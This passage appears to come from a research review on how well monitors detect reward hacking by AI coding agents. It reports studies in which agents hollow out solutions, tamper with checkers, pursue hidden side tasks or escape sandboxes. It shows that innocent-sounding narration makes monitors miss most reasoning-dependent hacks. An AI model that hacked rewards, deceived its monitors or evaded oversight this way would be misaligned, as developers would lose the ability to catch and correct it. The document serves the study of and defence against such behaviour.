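For the outcome-property and process evaluations, OpenAI reports a score if there are at least three positive cases. That is a low bar. When a monitor misses none of n hacks, the upper end of the Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For three hacks, this gives a possible miss rate of up to 56%. Shiromani and Richter's monitor missed none of DeepSeek's 21 hacks, but its true miss rate could still be up to about 15%. For GPT-5.4's 68 hacks, the upper limit is 5%.

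Even these limits may be too optimistic, because the formula treats every hack as independent. DeepSeek's 21 hacks came from 12 tasks, and hacks on the same task often resemble each other. If the monitor always caught all or none of the hacks on each task, there would be only 12 independent cases and the limit would be 24%. Shiromani and Richter account for this in their AUROC intervals by resampling whole tasks rather than single runs.

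The same caution applies to a finding of no effect. OpenAI studied runs in which the grader had access to the CoT, and could not distinguish the effect of that access on the grader from zero. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that this result only sets an upper limit on the effect, and that an effect below that limit could still have damaged monitorability substantially.

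Training runs with identical settings can end very differently, as they did for Anwar and colleagues, so sampling more outputs from one trained model doesn't show what another run would produce. Fu and colleagues averaged over four evaluation seeds, which control how answers are sampled, but used only one training seed. Their averages therefore describe those particular models more reliably than the training methods. OpenAI's tests of its suite on deliberately obfuscated models have a similar limit, and its researchers say they draw no strong conclusions from them.

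### Controls and separate data

If researchers rewrite a CoT to sound innocent and the monitor's catch rate falls, the drop could come from the change in meaning or from the rewording itself. A neutral paraphrase separates the two because it changes the wording but keeps the meaning, including any admissions. Shiromani and Richter tried this on 33 reasoning-dependent hacks. The monitor caught 91% with the original text, 85% after the paraphrase and 6% after the innocent rewrite. Rewording therefore accounts for about two of the hacks the monitor no longer caught, and the change in meaning accounts for most of the rest.

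As another control for intervention evaluations, OpenAI wrote examples in which the model mentions a hint and gives the hinted answer, but for a different reason. A monitor that only looks for the hint and the answer together would flag these examples, but OpenAI's monitor rarely flagged them.

Ideally, a probe's fitting and test sets should contain different tasks as well as different runs. Otherwise the probe may appear to detect hacking when it is only responding to a file or problem that was also in the fitting set.

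### Errors in the labels

When hacks are rare, small labelling errors can badly distort a catch rate. Suppose a language model labels the 10,000 runs in the earlier example, finding all 100 hacks but also marking 1% of the honest runs, or 99, as hacks. A perfect detector would then appear to catch only 100 of 199 hacks, about 50%, while a detector that made the same mistakes as the labeller would appear to catch them all.

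The second danger applies when the monitor and the labeller are both language models with similar instructions. In Shiromani and Richter's live test, a language model decided which runs were hacks by comparing them with a correct solution, and no person checked its labels. When it saw only the agent's commands and not the agent's account of them, its verdicts matched those it gave with the account on 92 to 97% of the runs that passed the task's check, but GPT-5.4's hack count rose from 68 to 75.

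Bad labels can also make a monitor look worse than it is. In two of OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors often flagged agents that had attempted the sabotage and failed. These flags counted as false positives under the tests' labels, although a developer would probably want to know about such attempts. OpenAI removed some of these runs as a short-term fix.

### Reading a reported result

- **Threshold:** Which honest runs set it, and what was the false-positive rate on other honest runs?
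- **Formula:** Does the score include false positives? *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that leaves them out, so a monitor that flags everything would get full marks. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports g-mean unsquared for outcome-property tests, which turns 0.40 into 0.63.
- **Measure:** Did anyone test a monitor? OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle measured how well models reason without a CoT and how well they control what it contains, which it calls imperfect proxies for monitorability.
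- **Base rate:** How common were hacks in the test, and how common are they likely to be in use?
- **Mix of hacks:** How many could a monitor catch from the actions alone? An average over all hacks can hide failure on the reasoning-dependent ones.
- **Sample:** How many hacks were there, from how many tasks and how many training runs?
- **Controls:** What did a neutral paraphrase do to the catch rate, and did the detector face tasks that played no part in fitting it?
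- **Labels:** Who or what decided which runs were hacks, and did a person check a sample?

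## How much do the actions alone give away?

An action-only monitor reads the task, the commands an agent ran, the files it edited and the resulting output. Researchers usually build one by blanking out the agent's commentary in a full transcript. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that current language-model monitors review an agent's actions, its CoT or both.

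An action-only monitor receives the agent's commands and their outputs but not its narration, so innocent narration can't mislead it. Telling a judge to ignore the narration doesn't give the same protection. In tests by Shiromani and Richter, a judge with that instruction still gave hacks much lower scores when the narration sounded innocent.

A monitor that sees only actions is protected from misleading narration, but an agent can still mislead it through code comments, file names and notes, which all count as actions. METR asked agents to complete a hidden side task while doing an ordinary task, and in a few runs the agent made the side task look like part of the main one. In one of these runs, every monitor gave a low suspicion score.

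### Tampering and work left out

How much the actions reveal depends on the kind of hack. For *Terminal Wrench*, the largest public collection used in this research, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,632 hacks and 2,352 honest runs on 331 command-line tasks. They told three agents (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to look for ways past each task's automatic checker, then sorted the hacks into overlapping categories. The most common is the hollow implementation, which passes the tests but contains no real logic (2,243 runs). In 1,071 runs the agent made up the expected output, in 529 it read the checker's source or answer key, and in 428 it replaced or patched system programs.

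Shiromani and Richter group these categories into two types: tampering, where the agent acts on the checker or on what the checker reads, and omission, where the agent leaves out work the task requires. Their action-only monitor caught 91% of tampering hacks and 64% of omission hacks.

A command that patches the program a checker relies on has few legitimate uses, so a monitor only has to notice it. When an agent leaves out part of a solution, there is no such command to notice, and the monitor has to work out what a proper solution would contain to see what is missing. In one task, an agent had to repair a disk-cloning script. It replaced the faulty section with a plain copy command instead of fixing it, and the checksums of the two disk images matched. An engineer might run any of the commands the agent ran for good reasons. The clearest evidence of a shortcut was the agent's own remark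 that it was bypassing the intended fix.

Language models are poor at noticing missing work even when nobody has tried to hide it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models on runs in which agents appeared to have finished a task but had not. On one benchmark of tool-using agents, no judge separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65. More information about the task didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC went from 0.640 to 0.632 when it was given the full specification, which was more than the agent had. The judges tended to treat a long, complicated series of tool calls as finished work, whether or not the calls had changed anything.

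### How "A False Average" divides the hacks

Shiromani and Richter tested how much a monitor that reads everything depends on the narration. They started with Gemini's 1,495 hacks in Terminal Wrench and dropped 400 whose commands openly named the exploit, which left 1,095 hacks to compare with 984 honest solves. A separate language model then replaced the narration of selected hacks with an innocent account of the same work, leaving every command and output unchanged.

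"Narration" here means the commentary an agent writes alongside each command. Many reasoning models also produce a longer hidden chain of thought, which the company running the model may not release. The main experiment covers only the visible commentary.

A hack counts as reasoning-dependent if GPT-5.4-nano catches it from the narration and actions together but Claude Sonnet 4.6 misses it from the actions alone. Each monitor's threshold was meant to flag 5% of honest solves. By this definition, 251 hacks, or 23% of the pool, were reasoning-dependent. Shiromani and Richter call the other 77% action-visible.

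The 23% depends on the monitor, the false-positive rate and which runs are included. When Bercovich and colleagues tried other action-only monitors and false-positive rates, the reasoning-dependent share ranged from 10% to 44%. It was 19% with the more capable GPT-5.4 reading the actions at a 5% false-positive rate. If the 400 dropped hacks had stayed in the pool and all counted as action-visible, the share would have been about 17%. Gemini's hacks were the hardest to recognise without narration. Given the actions alone, GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.88 on Gemini's hacks, 0.93 on Claude's and 0.95 on its own.

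### Why the pooled catch rate hides the weakness

Shiromani and Richter tested the innocent narration on 209 of the reasoning-dependent hacks. The held-out monitor, Sonnet, caught 96% of them with the original narration and 4% with the innocent one. On a random sample of 150 hacks of both kinds, its catch rate fell less, from 98% to 73%.

The difference is mostly a matter of proportions. If 23% of hacks lose 92 points and the rest lose nothing, the average falls by

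0.23 × 92 ≈ 21 points

The observed fall was 25 points, because the action-visible hacks lost a little as well. The reported rates imply these counts for the mixed sample:

| Kind of hack | Number | Caught with original narration | Caught with innocent narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-visible | 117 | 117 (100%) | about 108 (92%) |
| Reasoning-dependent | 33 | 30 (91%) | 2 (6%) |
| All | 150 | 147 (98%) | about 110 (73%) |

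When the narration is innocent, the monitor loses nearly all of the catches for which it needed the narration. The bottom row shows a loss of only a quarter because it also includes catches that didn't need the narration.

A pooled catch rate therefore depends on the mix of hacks as much as on the monitor. A monitor that caught every action-visible hack and no others would score 77% on this pool, and 95% on a pool where one hack in 20 was reasoning-dependent. If developers fix the tasks with the most blatant exploits, the same monitor's catch rate could fall because the remaining hacks are harder to catch.

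AUROC can hide the problem further. When Bercovich and colleagues removed all the narration from their hacks, GPT-5.4's AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, but the share of hacks it caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 44%.

Shiromani and Richter selected hacks that the actions don't reveal and then removed the evidence from everything else, so one could object that the collapse is true by definition. Their control for rewording answers part of this objection, since most of the hacks were still caught after a neutral paraphrase. They also tested the rewritten runs that come with Terminal Wrench, which omit mentions of hacking but keep the underlying reasoning. Sonnet still caught 56% of the 209 hacks in these runs, so deleting the admissions was not enough to produce the collapse.

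Better evidence comes from splitting the mixed sample by the dataset's own categories, which don't depend on a monitor. Innocent narration lowered the catch rate from 99% to 64% on omission hacks and from 97% to 87% on tampering hacks. The pattern is the same, but the drop on omission hacks is 35 points instead of 92, because the actions also reveal many omissions. The 92-point drop applies to hacks chosen because detecting them depended on the narration, so a developer shouldn't expect a loss that large on any broader category.

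### What live agents did

Deployed agents don't rewrite their narration after the fact, so Shiromani and Richter also tested what agents write as they work. They ran Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek ten times each on the 27 live tasks. In six of the ten runs they told the agent to hack and to describe its work innocently, in two they told it only to hack, and in the other two they gave it only the task. The agents got no feedback from the monitor.

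The runs with both instructions produced 127 hollow hacks, which are runs that passed the checker without the real work. An action-only monitor, with its own threshold for each agent, flagged nearly all of them:

| Agent | Hollow hacks | Flagged from actions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 38 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | 68 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 21 |

The actions already revealed almost everything the innocent narration could have hidden. The monitor that read both caught all 127, and it would have done so with very little information from the narration.

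This looks inconsistent with a pool in which 23% of hacks were reasoning-dependent, especially since the researchers chose the live tasks for their hollow implementations. The low threshold is part of the explanation. Honest solves in the live runs scored close to zero, so even a low score was enough to flag a run. A stricter cutoff of 0.5 on the action-only score would have missed 16 of the 127 hacks. The tasks also differ, as only 15 of the 251 reasoning-dependent hacks in the main experiment came from these 27 tasks.

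Shiromani and Richter then applied their innocent rewrite to the live hacks. The monitor still caught all 111 hacks with high action-only scores, but the number it caught among the other 16 fell to 13. At the higher threshold from the main experiment, it caught only eight of those 16 before the rewrite and five after. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but the losses occur where the main experiment would predict.

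For 13 of the 16, the researchers also had the agent's hidden CoT or a summary of it. At the same higher threshold, the monitor caught 11 of the 13 when it read the hidden reasoning and 5 when it read the rewritten narration. Nobody had tried to disguise the hidden reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show how well the monitor would work if someone did.

The live runs are good evidence that these agents didn't make their commands look innocent when told to cheat and sound innocent, but weaker evidence that they couldn't. The instruction to sound innocent covered only the narration, each run was a single attempt, and no reward depended on the monitor's score. An agent trained against an action-only monitor would have an incentive to make its commands look innocent.

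The labels add some uncertainty. A language model labelled the runs, and if it missed a subtle shortcut, it would have labelled that run an honest solve. Missing the same shortcut would then not lower the monitor's score.

Later models have done better against action-only monitoring in a different kind of test. UK AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly every attempt when escaping required the most complex actions.

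METR's side-task experiment fits that last result. Its strongest monitors almost always caught side tasks that took a lot of visible work. GPT-5, acting as the monitor, mostly missed side tasks that the agent could do almost entirely in its reasoning, with only a short answer left to write to a file. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could recognise some of these runs from the actions alone.

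### When the reasoning helps a monitor, and when it hurts

Access to the reasoning should help most in such runs. On average, METR's monitors caught 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks without its reasoning and 80% with it. The difference was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because the monitors already caught it so often without them. METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, so the benefit could be quite different with other tasks.

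*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Access to the CoT helped when the agent admitted to a side task that left no evidence in its tool calls. The paper still uses action-only monitoring as its main setting, since a CoT may be unavailable or unfaithful. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* also reports that action-only monitors scored much lower than monitors that read the CoT.

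The benefit of adding the CoT depends on what the model writes in it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted clues to a user's preferences either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool. Monitors then had to detect whether the model had adopted the preference in its answer. All 15 models tested were less likely to mention a decision to tailor the answer when the clue came from a tool. Adding the CoT detectably helped one monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the clue was in the user's message. It helped a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, in both cases.

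Arike and colleagues (2026), in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, found that monitors were sometimes more accurate without the reasoning. Shiromani and Richter suggest that pooling partly explains this result, because where most misbehaviour is visible in the actions, the reasoning adds little on average and can look like noise. The reasoning can also mislead a monitor by offering an excuse for the misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that this may happen even when the model isn't trying to deceive the monitor.

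Shiromani and Richter's mixed sample of 150 hacks contains an example of less information giving a better result. By the definition of the split, Sonnet caught the 117 action-visible hacks from the actions alone, which gives the following comparison:

| What Sonnet reads | Caught, original narration | Caught, innocent narration | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 78% | 78% | 6.5% |
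| Narration and actions | 98% | 73% | 8.4% |

Reading the narration raises the share of hacks caught by 20 points when the narration is candid, but lowers it by five when the narration is innocent, even though the monitor also flags more honest runs. If a share x of hacks had innocent narration, the monitor that reads everything would catch 98 − 25x percent of all hacks, which equals the 78% caught from actions alone when x is 0.8. On this sample, withholding the narration would catch more hacks only if more than about four in five had narration as innocent as the rewrites. The sample somewhat favours reading the narration, because it includes only hacks that GPT-5.4-nano had caught with the original narration.

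A monitor could instead score the reasoning and the actions separately and combine the results. Arnav and colleagues (2025) proposed this hybrid in *CoT Red-handed*, after finding that misleading rationalisations led CoT monitors to miss deliberate sabotage in tests. Shiromani and Richter tried a version of it on the reasoning-dependent hacks, combining Sonnet's score for the actions alone with its score for the narration and actions. Using the higher score caught 92% of the hacks with their original narration and 1% with the innocent narration. Using the average caught 91% and 0%.

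These hacks are hard to catch with any such combination of scores. The actions carry some evidence, since Sonnet's action-only scores ranked the hacks above honest solves with an AUROC of 0.74. But the group includes only hacks whose action-only scores fell below the threshold. Innocent narration lowered the other score to about the same level, so the combined score is low too.

A hybrid helps more with hacks that are visible in the actions. In the mixed sample, innocent narration led Sonnet to pass about nine of the 117 hacks that it had caught from the actions alone. If a run were flagged whenever either monitor raised an alarm, all nine would stay caught. But there would also be more false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 5% of honest runs will together flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their flags overlap. To get back to 5%, the developer would have to raise the thresholds,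 and might miss some of the nine again.

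## Can a different or larger judge see what the training judge missed?

If combining one judge's scores doesn't recover the hidden hacks, a developer can try a stronger judge. There are four ways to make a judge stronger, and each could fix a different kind of mistake.

| Change to the judge | Mistake it could repair |
|---|---|
| Another model family | A quirk of the training judge, such as passing any CoT that mentions a general method |
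| A larger model | A flaw in the reasoning that a small model can't spot |
| More reasoning time | A clue the judge could have understood but passed over |
| Better instructions or information | Too much weight on the agent's own account, or no idea of what a proper solution contains |

Most studies change several of these at once, so it's often unclear which change made the difference.

### Training against one judge and testing with another

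The most direct test is to train a policy against one judge and then score it with others. Very few studies do this. Anwar and colleagues trained policies against a Qwen judge and a Llama judge but scored each policy with the same judge it was trained against.

Wong and colleagues did use held-out judges. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with Qwen3 235B as the judge, then gave the responses from three training runs to three judges from other companies. All four judges had the same prompt, so the held-out judges differed from the training judge in family and size but not in instructions. Each judge uses only some of its parameters for any one token, so the table gives both total and active parameter counts.

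| Judge | Parameters, total | Parameters, active | Accuracy before training | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (training judge) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 87% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 92% | 33% |
| GLM 5.1 | 754 billion | 40 billion | 85% | 30% |

The held-out judges lost 70 to 80% as much accuracy as the training judge. With only three training runs, the estimates are too uncertain to rank the held-out judges (GLM's 95% interval is 12% to 48%).

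Some of the fall in accuracy may reflect a larger share of hacks among the responses rather than evasion. Before training, Qwen was 86% accurate on a validation set and caught 67% of the hacks in it. The reported rates imply that about 37% of the responses in that set were hacks. On a set made up entirely of similar hacks, Qwen's accuracy would be 67%, a fall of 19 percentage points. The same calculation gives a fall of 18 points for GLM, but only 5 for Kimi and 3 for DeepSeek, which caught more of the hacks before training. If the reported falls are in percentage points and measured from that validation set, most of the loss for Kimi and DeepSeek probably reflects a change in the hacks.

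The larger limitation is that the policy wrote no CoT, so the judges read its code, comments and any surrounding explanation. Hacks that got past the training judge were more likely to come with explanations and justifications, even though the prompt warned the judges not to treat these as faithful. That resembles obfuscated reasoning, but a policy with a separate CoT might learn something else. Published results for such a policy, trained against one judge and scored by a judge from another family, are hard to find.

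Wong and colleagues also tried different judges in the reward. GLM and Qwen had nearly the same accuracy before training, but with the loophole closed, the policy trained against GLM solved 19.4% of the test problems and the policy trained against Qwen solved 12.7%. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples therefore did not reliably predict how well a judge would work during training.

Their experiments with simulated judges suggest why. These judges gave the correct label, except that it was flipped at random for 10% or 30% of responses. They suppressed hacking at least as well as real judges of similar or higher accuracy. A policy can learn which hacks a real judge tends to miss, but random errors have no pattern to learn. A second judge likewise helps only to the extent that it misses different hacks. If two judges each miss 40% of hacks, 16% get past both when their errors are independent,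 and 40% do when they miss the same ones.

### Innocent narration across model families

The rewritten runs of Shiromani and Richter test whether judges from different families make the same mistakes, though without any training against a judge. GPT-5.4 wrote the innocent narration without seeing any monitor's score. On the mixed sample of 150 hacks, the rewrite lowered GPT-5.4-nano's catch rate from 100% to 78%. The catch rate of Claude Sonnet, which comes from a different company, fell to a similar level, 73%.

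The two models often gave the same run different suspicion scores, yet the same kind of narration misled both. On the original runs, their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.47, where 1 would mean that they ranked the runs in the same order.

The effect also appeared with a different agent and two more judges. On 96 reasoning-dependent hacks by Claude Opus, innocent narration lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's catch rate from 74% to zero and GPT-5.4's from 58% to 5%. Their AUROCs fell to 0.25 and 0.28, well below 0.5, so the judges usually rated the rewritten hacks as less suspicious than honest work.

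No judge's score guided these rewrites, so they can't have been fitted to one judge's quirks. They work because all of these judges tend to accept a plausible engineering reason for a shortcut. Training against a judge could produce some text that misleads any judge and some that misleads only the judge used in the reward. Using a judge from a different model family should help only with the second kind, which may be why the held-out judges of Wong and colleagues lost somewhat less accuracy than the training judge.

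### Larger judges and longer reasoning

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI tested many monitors on runs of GPT-5 Thinking and varied how much each monitor reasoned. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models improved with more effort. In a separate comparison with o4-mini as the monitored model, extra effort raised scores faster when the monitor could read the CoT than when it saw only actions and answers. A CoT contains more steps to check, so extra effort helps more. But OpenAI didn't train the monitored models to get past a judge, and the gains could be smaller when a policy has learned to make its reasoning look innocent.

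*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) compared Qwen judges with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on eight models that had learned to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks. Larger judges did better in every setting, but going from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped little. Hacks by stronger models were harder to catch, which the paper attributes to those models' higher-quality CoTs. A developer who upgrades the judge and the policy together may therefore detect hacks no better than before.

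Larger models weren't consistently better at detecting rewritten hacks either. Shiromani and Richter had three models score 100 hacks whose narration had been rewritten to sound innocent, along with 150 honest solutions. The AUROC was 0.57 for Qwen3-8B and 0.69 for Qwen3-32B, but only 0.62 for Claude Sonnet, which had been an excellent monitor of the original runs.

Wong and colleagues got mixed results from giving training judges more time to reason. When Qwen3 235B could reason before giving a score, it kept more of its accuracy, and its mistakes depended less on how the response was presented. GLM 5.1 kept less of its accuracy with reasoning, and its mistakes depended more on comments that explained or justified the hack. A judge can use the extra reasoning to check an excuse or to elaborate on it.

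*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), a small study, looked more closely at how a more capable judge fails. Agents had to reconcile delivery orders, and could raise a visible completion score without doing the work. The monitor's difficulty was in telling cheating from honest mistakes that left a similar gap between the score and the real progress. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced 60 runs, including 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. The study did not train the model against a judge.

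| Judge | Definition of manipulation in the prompt | Cheating caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two specific actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Any action that raises the score without real progress | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two specific actions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Any action that raises the score without real progress | 9 | 1 |

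Changing the Llama judge's prompt reduced missed cheating only by adding false alarms. With the broader definition, its AUROC for telling cheating from honest failures with an inflated score was 0.64, compared with 0.80 for Gemini. Gemini was also much better at the task itself, completing 9 of 10 clean runs, compared with 2 for the Llama model. However, Gemini's AUROC is uncertain, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.93, because there were only 14 positive cases.

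Kezendirane then scripted a kind of cheating that no prompt mentioned, in which the agent completed extra, irrelevant orders to raise the percentage done. Gemini's explanations usually described this correctly, but Gemini flagged none of the first 5 runs or 25 new ones. It treated the extra work as part of an incomplete task, even under the broader definition of manipulation. Since Gemini usually noticed the extra orders and still didn't flag them, a judge that is better at noticing details could make the same mistake.

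With the full log, the smaller Llama judge flagged all 25 of the new runs and none of 25 honest look-alikes. But its explanations described actions that had never happened, so there's little reason to expect its verdicts to stay correct on another kind of exploit.

### Seven ways to instruct the same judge

Better instructions are the simplest upgrade, since the developer can keep the same model. Shiromani and Richter tested several sets of instructions with Claude Sonnet as the judge on reasoning-dependent hacks. Sonnet read both the narration and the actions each time. Each set of instructions had its own threshold, meant to flag 5% of honest solves, but the actual rates were 5.3 to 8.4%.

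| What the judge received | Caught, original narration | Caught, innocent narration | Hacks scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 95% | 3% | 150 |
| Instructions to be sceptical and look for hollow solutions | 94% | 10% | 150 |
| Instructions to check the narration against the actions | 95% | 5% | 150 |
| A note saying which step to examine | – | 4% | 150 |
| Instructions to ignore the narration | 88% | 4% | 251 |
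| A warning and two examples of innocent narration over a hack | 89% | 20% | 100 |
| A genuine reference solution to the same task | – | 48% | 150 |

The rows use overlapping samples of different sizes, but the order hardly changes on 100 hacks that all seven versions scored. Of those hacks, the default judge caught 1%, the sceptical judge 11%, the judge with examples 20% and the judge with a reference solution 50%. The other three caught 5 or 6%.

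The disk-cloning task shows why the consistency check doesn't catch misleading narration. In the innocent version, the agent presents its plain copy as a simplification of an overcomplicated script and points to the matching checksums. A judge that checks these claims finds that the copy did run and the checksums do match. The narration also falsely suggests that the agent was trying to make the repair the task asked for, but no command or output records what the agent was trying to do, so nothing contradicts this suggestion. Sonnet's suspicion score for this run fell from 0.95 with the original narration to 0.10 with the innocent one.

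Across the sample, a separate language model gave the innocent versions and the originals almost the same average rating for how accurately they described the commands and outputs (0.96 and 0.97). When Shiromani and Richter had the narration of 50 hacks assert results that the run contradicted, 68% of the hacks still got past the monitor.

Pointing the judge to the decisive step fails for a related reason. In the cloning task, the judge can already see the copy command, and examining it more closely doesn't give the judge a reason to object.

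Sonnet did not follow the instruction to ignore the narration. Its average score was 0.84 with the original narration and 0.14 with the innocent one, even though the actions were identical in both versions of each run. Removing the narration wouldn't help on these hacks either, since Sonnet misses them from the actions alone.

Examples helped more than any instruction without them, though they lowered the catch rate on the original narration from 95% to 89%. The 20% figure is based on 100 hacks, so its 95% interval is about 13% to 29%. The agent also hadn't adapted its narration to a judge that knew about the tactic, and the figure could be lower if it had.

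Running several versions of the judge side by side added little. The default, sceptical, consistency and ignore-the-narration judges separately caught 3%, 10%, 5% and 4% of the hacks. Together they caught 13%, missing 219 of 251. They would have caught about 22% if each had caught different hacks.

These results come from fixed text, but a policy that trains against a better-instructed judge can keep adapting to it. In their arithmetic experiment, Anwar and colleagues added a line to the judge's prompt that prepared it for missing steps. The 7-billion-parameter model then took much longer to make the judge predict wrong answers, but it still succeeded 90% of the time by the end of training.

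### Evidence from outside the run

A judge given a reference solution can compare the agent's run with a genuine one instead of having to work out what proper work would contain. In the cloning task, this comparison could show how a real repair handles the cases that the agent's plain copy leaves out.

Shiromani and Richter found that a judge given a reference solution caught 72 of 150 hacks (48%, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 56%). The judge could still read the innocent narration, which may explain some of the misses. They suggest checking the work independently instead of asking a model to compare two accounts. An intermediate step would be to keep the reference solution but remove the narration.

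Reference solutions are practical for the many training tasks that someone has already solved, and for auditing a sample of runs. They are much less practical in deployment, where people usually give an agent work that nobody has done yet. Even in training, a policy may find a valid solution that looks nothing like the reference, so developers need to measure false alarms on varied honest work.

Giving a judge other kinds of information can make it worse. Kezendirane gave the judges the full log plus an automatic summary of how each action had changed the task's records. Under the narrower definition of manipulation, the summary raised the number of cases the Llama judge caught from 10 to 13 of 14, but doubled its false alarms on honest failures from 10 to 20 of 35. Gemini caught 6 cases with the summary, down from 10, and had one false alarm with or without it. A simple program with two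 rules, applied to the same kind of record, caught all 14 with one false alarm because its author knew both tricks in advance. It had no rule for the unfamiliar trick.

OpenAI tried to get new evidence by questioning the monitored model. After the model answered, researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, while its earlier reasoning was still in context. The monitor then read the new reasoning as well. This improved detection on average across four reasoning models, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. The benefit was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer. OpenAI calls the results preliminary. The method also depends on the model being more open in its second CoT than in its first, and a policy that has learned to keep hacks out of its reasoning may not be.

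### Poor judgement or a shared blind spot?

Stronger judges could help if many misses come from poor judgement rather than a lack of evidence. Anwar and colleagues expect this of current models, whose ability to reason in private codes is limited, and they recommend larger monitors, more computation and better prompting. The instruction tests partly support them. Showing Sonnet two examples of the tactic raised its catch rate from 3% to 20%, and the reference solution raised it to 48%, though neither added evidence about what happened in any particular run. So for nearly half of these hacks, the actions contained enough evidence for a judge that knew what proper work looked like.

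Some evidence suggests that the upgrades a developer can easily buy don't fix that weakness. Judges from three companies accepted the same innocent-sounding narration. Wong and colleagues tested held-out judges that were larger than the training judge and came from other model families, but these still lost most of the accuracy that the training judge lost. A developer who treats a second judge's approval as independent confirmation will be too confident that a run is clean.

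The evidence suggests that a different or larger judge is little help with hacks that come with a plausible excuse. For these, a reference solution or a direct test of the work helps more than another judge. A larger judge is more useful when the reasoning contains something it can check. In Yan and Hewitt's coding task, some CoTs included a draft of the solution, and a stronger monitor could work out whether the draft was correct. In another of their tasks, the reward favoured a bias about model identity that the CoTs rarely discussed, and the stronger monitor caught no more hacks than the weaker one.

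## What limits any judge that reads only the reasoning?

A stronger judge is still limited by what the CoT contains. Anwar and colleagues formalized this as a mathematical limit on every judge that reads the prompt and the CoT but not the output, whatever the judge's size or instructions.

### A ceiling on the gain from reading

The formal model has four parts: the prompt X, the CoT Z, the output O, and a property Y that the developer wants to detect, such as whether the run is a hack. The policy generates Z from X, then generates O from both. Y depends only on the prompt and the output. A palindrome program that just returns 5 and 3 is a hack whatever the CoT contains, so the CoT is evidence of a hack only to the extent that it helps predict the program.

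Suppose two ideal readers know exactly how the policy behaves and always make the best possible guess about Y. The first sees only the prompt, and the second also sees the CoT. The accuracy gained from reading the CoT is δ, which can't be negative because the second reader can always ignore the CoT.

Its upper limit depends on the conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|X). This is the average amount by which the CoT reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has the prompt. It is zero if hacks and honest runs on the same prompt come with the same mix of CoTs. If half of the runs are hacks and the CoT always settles the question, it is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). The bound is

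0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X))

Suppose half of a policy's runs are hacks and the prompt gives no clue which. In 10% of the hacks, the CoT contains a tell that never appears in honest runs. The other hacks have the same mix of CoTs as honest runs. A judge that doesn't see the CoT is right 50% of the time. The best possible judge that reads the CoT flags the runs with a tell, which are 5% of the total, and calls the rest honest. It is right about those 5% and about the 50% that are honest, so its accuracy is 55%.

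When there is no tell, the chance of a hack is 0.45/0.95, or 47%, so the reader is almost as uncertain as before. The information is

ln 2 − 0.95 × h(0.474) ≈ 0.693 − 0.657 = 0.036 nats

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. The bound is then √(2 × 0.036), or about 0.27. It would allow an accuracy of 77%, although no reader can do better than 55%.

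The bound is therefore only an upper limit on the gain. It is also higher than it needs to be, because the proof adds the changes in the probabilities of "hack" and "honest", even though one rises by exactly as much as the other falls. Counting the change once halves the bound to 0.13, which is still more than twice the real gain.

The gain can be zero even when the CoT carries more information than this. Suppose one run in five is a hack. A third of the CoTs look careless, and 40% of those runs are hacks. The rest look careful, and 10% of those runs are hacks. The CoT then carries about 0.059 nats of information, which puts the ceiling on the gain at 0.34. But even careless-looking CoTs come from honest runs 60% of the time, so the best guess is always "honest" and both readers are right 80% of the time. The CoT still helps rank runs, since a monitor that scored careless CoTs higher would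 have an AUROC of about 0.71.

The bound is most informative when the CoT carries almost no information about hacking beyond what is in the prompt. If it carries none, no judge can gain anything by reading it. High accuracy requires a lot of information. Anwar and colleagues calculate that when hacks and honest runs are equally common, a judge needs at least 0.08 nats for 70% accuracy, 0.37 for 90% and 0.64 for 99%.

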